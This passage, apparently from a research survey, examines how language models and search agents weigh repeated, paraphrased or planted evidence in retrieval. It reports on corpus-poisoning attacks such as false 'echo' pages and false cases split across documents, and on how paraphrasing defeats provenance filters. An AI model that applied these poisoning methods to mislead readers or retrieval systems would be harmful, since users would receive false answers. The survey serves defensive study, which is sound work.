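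*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions, which suggests that the effect depends on the model and the setting. Paraphrases are harder to detect. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that redundant paraphrased evidence can change a model's answer, and that explicit conflicting evidence weakens this effect but does not eliminate it. Larger models gave more stable answers.

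*Evidence laundering*, an EMNLP 2026 conference paper by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, found the same weakness in research agents, which treat paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. According to Yang and colleagues, Zhou's team reduced the effect with a "provenance gate", which merges pages that share the same underlying writing structure.

Some models notice when sources share an origin, even without being trained to do so. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave 12 models sets of five pages about invented subjects, with citations that showed which page relied on which. In one set, every page dates the founding of Veramoor to 1204, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 traced it to the guess. Across 100 such sets, seven models presented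 the claim as established 29 to 96% of the time, and the other five did so at most 5% of the time. Those five still accepted 79 to 100% of similar claims that rested on independent primary records, so they were not rejecting every claim.

However, the forum writer's admission reveals the answer, so Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 more pairs in which every page had the same neutral tone. Within each pair, only two citations differed, and these determined whether the pages had one origin or two. The table shows how often seven of the models presented the claim as established.

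| Model | One shared origin (of 100) | Two independent origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers decisively. Claude Haiku had accepted just 2% of the claims that openly came from a weak source, so its caution there came from the forum post's wording, not from the citations.

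A model that accepts both versions may still be reasoning well. If sources are right 80% of the time, one origin gives odds of 4 to 1 and two give 16 to 1. A model that states a claim as fact whenever the odds are above 3 to 1 would accept both. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may just have a different threshold.

As with track records, the models could recognise weak support when asked but did not use this ability by default, which is harder to excuse. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the origin in 91 of the 100 shared-origin cases when asked to, yet presented 89 of the claims as established. GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 openly weak claims when asked. When it wrote a briefing on the pages and then answered from the briefing alone, it presented 76 of them as established. Attaching its own verdict to the briefing cut this to 3.

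### Training a model to give the same answer with and without repetition

Schuster and colleagues' remedy uses two copies of one model. The teacher stays frozen, and the student learns by LoRA. For each conflict, the researchers made a plain prompt $U$ with one table on each side and a prompt $R$ in which one of the tables, chosen at random, appeared again. With $f_t$ and $f_s$ as the probabilities that teacher and student give to the two answers, the loss is

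$$\mathcal{L} = 0.2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\big) + 0.8\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\big)$$

The term with weight 0.2 keeps the student close to the teacher on plain prompts. The term with weight 0.8 compares the student's answer to the repeated prompt with the teacher's answer to the plain prompt. The teacher never receives the repetition, so the repetition cannot affect the teacher's answer.

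Suppose the teacher gives the newspaper's answer a probability of 0.7 on the plain prompt. The student also gives 0.7 there, but only 0.4 when the other side's table appears twice. The divergence on the repeated prompt is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3\ln(0.3/0.6)$, or about 0.18, which gives a loss of about 0.15. A student that ignored sources and always gave 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.08. The loss is zero only if the student gives 0.7 on both prompts, so it rewards keeping the original preference as well as resisting repetition, without needing a label for the correct answer.

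The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individual people, then ran 200 updates on the plain-prompt term alone. They tested the resulting model on other fictional subjects, with government agencies and social media users as the sources. The table gives averages over seven training runs, in points.

| Comparison | Effect of repetition | Preference for government without repetition |
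|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The 79.2% reduction and 72.5% retention both come from the comparison with no named source. In the comparison with social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3% and the preference for government sources grew. The tests used types of source that were absent from training, so the student had not just memorized a ranking of newspapers and people.

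The fine-tuned model was also prompted to consider credibility, so part of the improvement may come from the prompt. The task was also simple, since the repeated tables were identical and the model chose between two answers without writing out any reasoning. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in this setting.

A more basic limitation is that the student trained only on repetitions that deserved no weight, so it never saw agreement that should have counted. If two newspapers had investigated separately and reached the same value, the odds in its favour should have risen from 4:1 to 16:1. After training, the student's preferences differed less between cases where two social media users shared one table and cases where each had their own. That is right if one user copied the other, but wrong if both checked the fact. The method teaches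 a model to discount repeated text, which is easier than recognising independent support.

### EchoSpec's five changes to the collection

The echoes in *EchoSpec* are paraphrases, and the agent has to search for the evidence that would expose them. It can search 21 million short Wikipedia passages up to four times, receiving three passages per search. Each question takes at least two steps, and one known passage states the answer. For example, one question is when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery's Wikipedia article names William Randolph Hearst, and Hearst's article gives the year as 1887.

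Yang and colleagues change the collection in five ways, each with a known correct output. The table applies them to this question.

| Change | Contents of the collection | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated evidence | Paraphrases of the Hearst passage added | 1887 |
| False echoes | Up to eight short pages that assert 1890 | 1887 |
| True echoes | The same short pages, asserting 1887 | 1887 |
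| Rewritten evidence | The Hearst passage edited to give 1890 | 1890 |
| Deleted evidence | No related passage with the answer | Abstain |

An agent that believes the most frequent answer fails on the false echoes, but an agent can pass all five by ignoring every short page, using the Hearst passage when it can find it, and abstaining when it can't. An agent trained on these changes therefore learns to look for the primary source. Like Schuster and colleagues' examples, the changes include no case in which several independent reports should outweigh one.

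Before training, eight false echoes overturned 58 to 73% of previously correct answers in the five base models and seven released search agents that Yang and colleagues tested. A single echo overturned 29 to 48% in the three sizes of Qwen2.5 they examined most closely and in Search-R1, an open agent trained by reinforcement learning. Larger models were no more resistant, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 deferring to eight echoes on 63% of questions and the 7-billion-parameter version on 61%.

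The echoes also led Search-R1 to run fewer searches. It averaged 2.49 per question in the unaltered collection, 1.89 with eight false echoes and 1.91 with eight true ones. On the Flannery question, its first three results were all echoes, and it immediately answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

### Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning

Training begins with the demonstrations of careful searching. For 3,968 questions, the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B search using the hidden note that names the right articles, because without the note it follows the echoes as often as the smaller models do. They kept 3,582 successful runs, gave priority to those that recovered from echoes after at least three searches, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter agent on them.

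Reinforcement learning then ran for 200 updates. In each update, the agent attempted each of 12 questions six times with the unaltered collection and six times with a changed version. The reward included the penalty for wrong answers and the bonus for finding the evidence. The agent never received the same passage twice within one attempt, so a new search could bring up pages that the echoes had pushed down the ranking.

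GRPO has nothing to reinforce when the echoes mislead all six attempts. Yang and colleagues' solution mixes the average from the unaltered collection, $\bar{R}_{\text{id}}$, into the baseline for the changed one, $\bar{R}_T$:

$$A_i = R_i - \big[(1-\eta)\bar{R}_T + \eta\bar{R}_{\text{id}}\big]$$

Suppose all six misled attempts earn −0.1, the attempts in the unaltered collection average 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.35. Each misled attempt gets an advantage of −0.21 instead of zero, so training discourages what the agent did. The mixed baseline did not help. With eight echoes, deference was 31.5% with it and 28.9% without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The final version leaves the mixed baseline out.

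The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter agent with partial versions of it and with other methods. All values are percentages. "Primary found" is the share of attempts that retrieved the passage with the answer. The last two columns show results for eight echoes.

| Agent | Deference, 1 echo | Deference, 3 echoes | Deference, 8 echoes | Primary found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
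| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Search-R1, at least three searches | 20.2 | 36.0 | 55.5 | 29.5 | 11.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.4 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| Demonstrations only | 20.8 | 35.0 | 47.2 | 21.0 | 13.9 |
| EchoSpec, both stages | 14.3 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4 | 41.7 | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
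| Untrained, with MADAM-RAG | 7.4 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 13.8 | 19.4 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

EchoSpec reduced deference with eight echoes from 58.8% to 28.9%. Deference after training was similar for Qwen2.5-3B (30.4%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.6%). On the Flannery question, Hearst's name appeared among the first results, and the trained agent searched for his biography, then for his start in publishing, and answered 1887.

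Both stages contributed, and the demonstrations depended on a stronger teacher. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own demonstrations, with the same hidden note, deference after both stages was 51.5%. The details of the reward mattered less. Removing the penalty for wrong answers left deference at 29.3%, and removing the bonus for finding evidence left it at 29.1%, although without the penalty the agent abstained less often when the evidence was missing. Each variant was run only once, but the results suggest that most of the resistance came from practice on altered collections after good demonstrations.

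### Why accuracy stayed low

The trained agent still answered only 16.7% of the questions correctly with eight echoes present. The questions were already hard, and it answered 27.3% correctly in the unaltered collection. It kept about three-fifths of its accuracy under attack, while Search-R1 kept about a quarter. The main obstacle to a correct answer was that the agent never retrieved the primary passage in almost three-quarters of its attempts with eight echoes.

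Results with better retrieval confirm this. With five passages per search instead of three, the agent found the primary passage in 34.8% of attempts and its accuracy rose to 20.2%. A filter that dropped passages nearly identical in meaning had a similar effect, with rates of 36.2% and 20.2% respectively. Neither change reduced deference, which stayed at about 29%.

Yang and colleagues are only partly right that the original failure lies in the search and that untrained agents weigh evidence well once they have it. When the untrained agent retrieved the primary passage, it still followed eight echoes 30.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% when it did not retrieve the passage. When forced to make at least three searches, Search-R1 found the primary passage slightly more often than EchoSpec did, but still deferred to the echoes on 55.5% of questions. More searching is not enough if the agent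 uses the extra searches to confirm the false answer. For example, when asked who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, Search-R1 used its second search to look up the name the echoes had supplied.

Training made the agent more likely to find the primary passage and better at using it. When the trained agent had that passage, it followed the echoes on 5.6% of questions in one test set and 13.0% in the other, compared with 31.9% and 57.0% when it didn't. The primary passage may be easier to find on easier questions, so these comparisons don't measure its effect exactly.

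True echoes differ from false ones only in the answer, so comparing their effects also shows how much echoes influence a model. Search-R1 answered about 56% of questions correctly with eight true echoes and about 7% with eight false ones, a gap of 49 points. The gap was about 41 points for the untrained Qwen model and 27 for EchoSpec. EchoSpec's training reduced the influence of echoes but didn't eliminate it. Some of this influence is reasonable, because an unsupported claim is still weak evidence when an agent finds nothing better.

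The gain does not seem to come from relying more on memory. When the researchers edited the primary passage to state a different answer, the trained agent gave the new answer on about 15% of questions, up from 9% before training. An agent that had learned to rely on memory would have given it less often. Both before and after training, the share was a little over half the agent's accuracy in the unaltered collection, so training did not noticeably change its tendency to follow edited evidence.

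### Filtering copies and debating documents

TrustRAG, a filter that needs no training of the answering model, groups similar passages and removes clusters that look planted. It cut the untrained Qwen model's deference with eight echoes to 22.8%, lower than EchoSpec's 28.9%. The two rates are only roughly comparable because each covers only the questions that agent had previously answered correctly, about 180 for the filtered model. The six-point difference could be due to chance.

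The filter's advantage also appears only when there are many copies. With three echoes, deference was 41.7% with TrustRAG and 23.9% with EchoSpec, presumably because a small group of copies is harder to identify as a cluster. TrustRAG also can't supply evidence that wasn't retrieved. On the Flannery question, it removed the false pages, but the untrained model then stopped and abstained. The filter can remove good evidence too. When the researchers added paraphrases of the true passage, accuracy was one to five points lower with the filter than without it.

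The two methods work well together because the filter removes copies from the results and the trained agent searches for the passages those copies displaced. Together they reduced deference with eight echoes to 12.8% and raised accuracy to 19.0%, the best balance in the comparison.

Filters that look for shared wording did worse. Yang and colleagues tested a provenance gate like the one in *Evidence laundering*, and deference with eight echoes was 59.4%, about the same as with no defence. Their echoes share no template, so the gate had little to detect. An attacker who paraphrases thoroughly enough can defeat this kind of filter.

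MADAM-RAG, introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), instead keeps every passage and assigns each one to a separate copy of the language model. Each copy first answers from its own passage alone, so the number of passages on each side can't affect its first answer. Another model then summarises the answers and the reasons for them, and the copies may revise their answers in further rounds. With Llama-3.3-70B, the method raised accuracy by up to 15.8 points on a test of resistance to misinformation.

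The protection against counting ends when the summary begins, because eight documents still produce eight supporters. The 2025 paper reports that a substantial gap remains when the evidence is unevenly divided between the answers. In Yang and colleagues' test, MADAM-RAG with the smaller Qwen model deferred on 7.4% of questions with one echo and 48.4% with eight. Much of its resistance to a single echo came from rarely answering, since it abstained on 76% of questions in the unaltered collection.

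Some methods treat agreement itself as the sign of credibility, which makes copies more persuasive. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, convert each document into a vector and give a higher score to documents that lie close to the others. For documents $i$, $j$ and $k$ with squared distances $\delta$ between them, the estimated distance of $i$ from the truth is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\delta_{ij} + \delta_{ik} - \delta_{jk})$$

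and the credibility score is one divided by this distance. Take two copies of a false claim that are 0.1 apart, and a true passage at a distance of 1 from each. The copies have an estimated distance of 0.05 and a score of 20, while the true passage has an estimated distance of 0.95 and a score of about 1. The method raised accuracy on most of the ordinary question sets its developers tried, where errors tend to be scattered. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, and they argue that this is rare in practice. An attacker can make it common for a chosen question.

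### False cases divided among several documents

An echo states the whole false claim, so a filter has something to match. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, studied an attack that splits a false case across several plausible documents. No single document looks clearly malicious, because each contains only part of the case and they exert their influence when read together. A program that scored documents one at a time classified most of them as normal, but flagged far more of the text from a direct attack.

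The researchers tested 108 combinations of question set, search method, number of retrieved passages, databases and answering model. They used a regression to estimate how much each choice separately affected the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

| Choice | Average change in attack success (points) |
|---|---|
| False documents in two databases instead of one | +11.0 |
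| gpt-oss-120b as the answering model instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Five retrieved passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Graph-based search instead of keyword search | −6.4 |
| Two databases in total instead of one | −8.4 |

Retrieving more passages helped EchoSpec's agent find the primary source, but here it strengthened the attack by bringing in more parts of the false case together. Adding a second database helped when that database was clean. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of clean sources, but the second database held the same data as the first, so it added copies of good passages and no independent sources. A reader that had learned to ignore all repetition might therefore lose some of this protection.

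Tracing citations would not necessarily expose the attack. The false documents all come from one person's plan, but they need not cite or copy one another. Each could therefore count as a separate root under the definition in *Stored Is Not Supported*, unless the system refuses to accept it as a source at all. The opening calculation still offers some protection, because a reader that allows for even a small chance of coordination will not become nearly certain from the agreement of several unknown sources alone.

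None of the trained readers described so far has faced this attack. Pereira and colleagues used two off-the-shelf answering models, and Schuster and colleagues' student model saw only exact copies. EchoSpec's agents saw only pages that each stated the complete false answer, so they could learn to distrust such pages as bare claims. A document that supplies one plausible piece of background lacks that cue.

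## Checking that the reader still accepts correct but unfamiliar evidence

A reader model that has learned to reject false claims may also reject true ones that are new to it. Suppose Adams directed a museum when the model finished training, Baker took over last month, and the retriever returns an accurate news report of the change. The report resembles the false passages in the model's training data because it also contradicts something the model learned earlier. If the model still answers "Adams", it has overcorrected, and retrieval has failed to correct its outdated knowledge.

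### Four combinations of memory and passage

Researchers can detect overcorrection if they sort test questions by whether the model answered correctly without passages and whether the passages it then receives are correct.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Both agree, so almost any rule works | Shows whether the reader resists false passages |
| Memory wrong | Shows whether the reader accepts new facts | Neither is any help, so the reader should abstain or keep searching |

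Overcorrection is visible on questions where the reader's memory is wrong and the passage is right. A reader that ignores every passage gets these questions wrong, even though it answers perfectly when its memory is right.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports accuracy for all four combinations, comparing Knowledgeable-R1, which reinforces answers from memory, with ordinary GRPO. The reader is Qwen2.5-7B, and the untrained model's answers determine whether its memory counts as right.

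| Memory | Passage | GRPO (%) | Knowledgeable-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.15 | 95.21 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.50 | 79.62 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.20 | 69.06 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.42 | 22.62 |

The paper labels these as results for multi-step questions, but they match its results for questions with several conflicts. Elsewhere it reports 79.62% for remembered questions with false passages in the set with several conflicts, and 89.61% for the multi-step set.

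Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33.12 points where memory was right and the passage wrong, and lost 3.14 where memory was wrong and the passage right. Let $f$ be the share of these conflicts in which the passage is wrong. Counting only these two combinations, the trade pays if

$$33.12\,f > 3.14\,(1-f), \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad f > \frac{3.14}{33.12+3.14} \approx 0.087$$

Knowledgeable-R1 does better than GRPO once false passages cause about 9% of conflicts. For that to happen, about 22% of all passages would have to be false. The second figure is higher because the untrained model had memorized only about a quarter of these answers, so a correct passage is much more likely to contradict it than a false one is.

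Including the other two combinations lowers the requirement to about 9.5% of passages, mainly because accuracy also rose where the model's memory and the passage were both wrong. This is probably because training improved the model's recall, so it could answer some questions it had previously got wrong.

The paper doesn't give all four combinations for every test, but the missing one follows from its other figures. If the model remembers a share $m$ of the answers, its overall accuracy with correct passages is

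$$A = m\,A_{\text{remembered}} + (1-m)\,A_{\text{not remembered}}$$

Solving for the last term reproduces the published 69.06% and 72.20%, so the same calculation should work for the other tests. The table shows accuracy under GRPO, then under Knowledgeable-R1. The last column gives the share of conflicts that must come from false passages before Knowledgeable-R1 is more accurate overall than GRPO.

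| Reader and questions | Memory right, passage wrong (%) | Memory wrong, passage right (%) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, several conflicts | 46.5 → 79.6 | 72.2 → 69.1 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-step | 57.6 → 89.6 | 71.6 → 67.1 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-step | 62.5 → 66.0 | 72.0 → 73.1 | No loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several conflicts | 71.4 → 75.6 | 74.6 → 75.5 | No loss |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multi-step | 72.7 → 88.8 | 70.6 → 65.2 | 25% |
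| Llama-3.1-8B, single-step | 70.8 → 81.8 | 71.9 → 67.6 | 28% |

Acceptance of correct passages fell in four of the six tests. The losses are small, and some may be due to chance. In the first row, the percentages imply a difference of 14 questions out of 446. But Llama's break-even points show that the trade-off between resistance and acceptance can be much worse than the first row suggests.

These losses are relative to GRPO, not the untrained reader. By the same calculation, untrained Qwen answered only about 60% of questions correctly in the first row when its memory was wrong and the passage was right. Both kinds of training therefore made the reader better at using unfamiliar evidence, perhaps partly through practice with the question format, but Knowledgeable-R1 improved it less than GRPO did.

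### Adjusting the balance

The developers also removed parts of Knowledgeable-R1 one at a time. On the questions with several conflicts, the versions that resisted more false passages generally accepted fewer true ones. The most resistant version scored 82.80% against false passages and 66.82% on true passages with facts the model didn't remember. A version with a fixed penalty for wrong memory answers scored 52.23% and 72.65% on the same two measures. This is further evidence that the method mainly changes how willing the reader is to trust its memory in general, since a reader that could tell true passages from false ones could have improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

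A trainer can set that willingness by changing the weights on the training objectives. Knowledgeable-R1 normally weights its three objectives equally. Doubling the weight on answering with passages had the following effect.

| Training | Correct passages (%) | False passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.36 | 19.74 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, equal weights | 75.51 | 37.34 |
| Knowledgeable-R1, double weight on passages | 78.04 | 32.73 |

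With the double weight, the reader beat GRPO on both kinds of passage, so the method doesn't have to cause the loss. The developers still prefer equal weights as the safer default. By these figures, equal weights give higher accuracy than the double weight only if more than about 35% of passages are false. Few ordinary search collections are likely to contain that many false passages, although an attacker could make the share much higher in the results for a chosen question.

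### Why familiar questions hide the problem

Most benchmarks for misleading passages alter well-known facts, so a model can score well by trusting its memory. Many researchers also discard questions the model can't answer unaided, which removes every question where overcorrection could appear.

Adding accurate passages as a control is of limited help, because they also mostly state facts the model already knows. If a model remembers a share $m$ of the answers, a loss of 10 points on the questions it doesn't remember lowers its overall accuracy by $10(1-m)$ points. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 answered 912 of 1,000 English medical exam questions correctly without documents. A 10-point loss on the other 88 would lower its overall accuracy by less than one point.

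Some diagnostic measures have the same limitation. The Knowledgeable-R1 paper measures how much the passages change the model's output probabilities, and finds a smaller change than under GRPO. It takes this as evidence that the reader has learned to set aside unreliable text. But it ran the test only on false passages, and a reader that gave less weight to all passages would also show a smaller change.

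Even the four-way test doesn't distinguish between a model that has no answer in memory and one that is confident in a false answer, because it counts memory as wrong in both cases. A reader that follows the passage only when it has no answer in memory would do well on obscure facts but still reject the report about the museum's new director. A test therefore also needs facts that the model learned correctly but that have since changed.

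### Pairing true updates with false ones

A fairer test is to ask the same question under four conditions and mark in advance which source should prevail, as Huang (2026) proposes in a November survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The table applies these conditions to the museum, whose director the reader remembers as Adams.

| Condition | What the reader receives | Suitable response |
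|---|---|---|
| Verified update | The museum's dated notice that Baker has taken over | Baker |
| Plausible false update | An unsupported page that names Clark as the new director | Adams with a caveat, or abstention |
| Insufficient evidence | An article on the history of the building | Adams with a caveat, or abstention |
| Counterfactual document | A short story with Davis as director, and an instruction to answer from the story | Davis |

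A simple score for the first two conditions is

$$P(\text{switch} \mid \text{verified update}) - P(\text{switch} \mid \text{false update})$$

A reader that always keeps its remembered answer scores zero, and so does one that always adopts the page's answer. To score well, a reader has to change its answer more often when the update is credible than when it isn't. It can't use memory to choose between Baker and Clark, because its training data doesn't name either as director.

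The two updates must differ in something that bears on reliability. Huang suggests keeping the candidate answers fixed while varying the dates, the task instruction and whether the sourcing is independent. Huang also suggests separating a source's authority from how persuasively it is written, because otherwise a reader might pass the test by preferring confident prose.

Scoring a reader only on whether its answer is true can also be unfair. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging a model's change of answer by the support it had at the time, since good evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim can happen to be true. A reader that chose the newspaper's date for the village mill would be wrong about one time in five without having judged badly. Marking which source deserves belief lets researchers tell bad luck from poor judgement.

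*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) shows how to collect facts that are newer than the models. Its 225 facts all changed value after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model it tests. They include 62 from the US drug regulator, 52 from finance, 47 from sport and 43 about people. A set of unchanged facts is the control. The models can search, open pages and look for text within them. In one task, a model checks a claim that contains either the current value or the outdated one, so its acceptance rates for the two can be compared.

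The same 225 facts, each paired with an invented newer value, could supply the first two conditions of Huang's test. A distrustful reader may decline to answer instead of repeating the old value, so a study of overcorrection would also need to count abstentions, which the accuracy measure in *Retrieved but Not Read* excludes.

Untrained readers can make good use of new facts. Huang cites a 47.0-point gain in GPT-4's strict accuracy on FreshQA when search results were added to the prompt. FreshQA has 500 questions, including some about changing facts and some with false premises, and strict accuracy requires every statement in the answer to be correct. None of the trained readers described so far has a reported score on a comparable set of recent facts. The closest substitute is EchoSpec's test with an edited primary passage, where training slightly raised the share of new answers.

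### Fabrication after training on misleading evidence

Training on misleading passages can also make an agent's reasoning depend less on what it retrieves. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this by replacing the correct evidence with misleading text for 5% of the training questions given to several search agents. They chose questions on obscure subjects that the model could already answer. On those questions, relying on memory was the easiest way to earn the reward.

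GPT-5.6 Sol then judged whether each agent's reasoning or final answer depended on the information supplied. Huang and colleagues call a failure on this test "evidence fabrication", even if the answer is correct. The rate of evidence fabrication rose from 16.08% to 18.23% for Search-R1 and from 13.19% to 14.98% for another agent, IKEA.

The increase is modest for Search-R1, and distrust may not explain all of it. Fabrication was about three times as common in Search-R1's wrong answers (24.14%) as in its correct ones (7.57%), so anything that makes the agent less accurate also raises the overall rate. The corrupted training lowered Search-R1's average accuracy from 41.5% to 37.6%. That many extra wrong answers would alone add about 0.65 points to the fabrication rate, roughly a third of the rise. The rest is consistent with an agent that learned to rely more on memory.

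SOAR's training method is meant to prevent this. For each search, the model first writes down what it remembers, without seeing its earlier reasoning. It then receives this text alongside the search results and declares which source it used. The reward includes a bonus if the answer matches the declared source. The fabrication rate was 4.05% after normal training and 4.38% after corrupted training. Without the bonus, it was 6.75% after normal training.

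Part of SOAR's advantage may come from the scoring, because the workflow adds remembered text to what the agent reads, and the judge could therefore count an answer from memory as grounded in the supplied information. SOAR also rewards agreement with the declared source rather than a correct judgment of its reliability. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested SOAR against malicious misinformation.

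### Abstaining when the evidence exists

Excessive distrust can also lead a reader to decline questions it could have answered. Yang and colleagues compared how often EchoSpec's agents abstained when the evidence was missing and when it was present.

| Trained agent | Evidence deleted (%) | Evidence intact (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

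The Qwen agent was not very selective about when it abstained. If half of all questions had no evidence, 57% of its abstentions would be on those questions, compared with 50% for an agent that abstained at random. For Llama, the figure would be 68%.

However, the 27.8% includes reasonable abstentions, because "intact" means only that the passage was somewhere in the collection, and the agent often failed to find it within four searches. The Qwen agent answered 27.3% of the questions correctly in the unaltered collection and about 45% wrongly, so overconfidence is a bigger problem for it than caution. A direct measure of overcorrection would count only the abstentions that came after the agent had retrieved the right passage.

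### How often models override their evidence

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, measure how often models override retrieved evidence. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA into about 35,000 smaller ones. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B answered each smaller question from the evidence alone, from memory alone, and from both together. The researchers labelled evidence as overridden when retrieval had found relevant text and the evidence-only answer failed, but an answer that could draw on memory succeeded.

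By this definition, the models overrode the evidence on 28.4% of the medical items and 42.3% of the HotpotQA items. The medical rate ranged from 12.5% for Gemini to 38.2% for Llama. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0% of the medical items and 5.8% of the HotpotQA items, so Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail to use good evidence.

The definition doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because relevant text may not contain the answer. One of the paper's examples asks whether the football player Billy Vessels won the Heisman Trophy. The model refused to answer from the evidence alone, and both answers that used memory were correct. The item counts as overridden evidence, although the paper notes that the retrieved text did not fully support the answer. Here the model used memory to supply what the text lacked, as a user would want.

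Overcorrection is nearly the reverse case, in which the evidence alone gives the right answer and adding memory makes it wrong. The published rates don't measure this separately, but they suggest that banning the use of memory would hurt performance, since allowing it raised GPT-4o mini's F1 score on hard HotpotQA questions from 0.411 to 0.609. All three models are also old, so the rates may not describe current ones.

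### When a reader should follow its documents

Some researchers regard resistance to retrieved text as the main problem to fix. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) describe a model that dates the start of Britain's right-to-buy housing scheme to 1979, although the retrieved passage correctly gives 1980. They examined 500 conflicts from Natural Questions by converting the model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In 282 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final output. In 128 of those, it lost first place only at the last layer.

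They attribute the loss to feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that many researchers believe store facts. Their method, CoRect, picks the word that the prompt makes most likely relative to a prompt with only the instructions, with a preference for words in the passage that the model attends to. If $w$ is the direction in the model's internal state that favours this word, and $u_l$ is what feed-forward layer $l$ adds to the state, the method corrects every layer that pushes against the word by adding

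$$\phi_l = -\alpha\,\frac{u_l^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If a layer lowers the score of "1980" by 2, setting $\alpha$ to 1 cancels the reduction, and setting $\alpha$ to 1.5 turns the reduction into an increase of 1.

The analysis is reasonable evidence that models sometimes have the right answer available and fail to give it. But a word that briefly ranks first isn't necessarily the model's conclusion, and Ma and colleagues accept that some rank changes may be part of legitimate reasoning. CoRect also doesn't check whether the passage is true. Given only the blog post about the Nobel Prize, it would probably select "Albert" and suppress the layers that favour "Wilhelm".

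Telling a model to put documents first carries the same risk. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems on questions each had answered correctly from memory, after changing one statement in the evidence to support a wrong answer. One prompt told the systems to treat documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the other let them overrule documents with their own knowledge. Across three question sets, the average rate of false answers was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher with the document-first prompt. On TriviaQA, that prompt raised the rate from about 8% to 20% for GPT-5.6 and from about 6% to 16% for Claude Opus 4.6.

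A separate test used 500 questions and two 8-billion-parameter models to find out whether the document-first prompt also had a benefit. The prompt raised the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. On questions the models had originally got wrong, the test did not establish that the prompt led to more corrections from accurate evidence. Such a benefit is still possible, but these results don't support the easiest defence of a general rule to trust documents, which is that it helps models correct their mistakes.

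The rule does hold when the document itself defines the right answer. Huang distinguishes asking who holds an office today from asking who holds it according to a given document. A summary should report what its source states, and a question about a contract or a short story should be answered from the text. A company's assistant should likewise give the refund period in the current policy, even if a different period was common in the model's training data. In these cases, a reader that substitutes its own knowledge is wrong, even if that knowledge is true of the wider world.

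When a question is about the world, a reader should trust a document only as far as it is reliable and up to date. A reader that also answers questions about what a document says needs training examples of both kinds. RbFT, Knowledgeable-R1 and *Faithfulness-QA* each cover only one kind, so none teaches a reader to adjust its trust in the document to the kind of question.

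## Testing on subjects, writers and search engines absent from training

If test questions are made the same way as the training questions, a reader model can do well on them by learning patterns specific to that method, such as the style of one writing model or the rank at which the true passage usually appears. Researchers call a test out of distribution when it differs from the training data in a way that could matter. For a reader model meant to judge sources, seven changes matter most.

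| What changes | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A reader trained on films and sport also rejects false passages on medicine | It resists only where it remembers the answer |
| Writer of the false text | Deference stays the same when another model or a person writes the passages | Deference rises although the claims are no more plausible |
| Kind of falsehood | A reader trained on swapped names also doubts a misleading statistic | It detects only swapped names |
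| Search engine | Accuracy and deference hold when another program ranks the passages | The reader had relied on the usual ranking |
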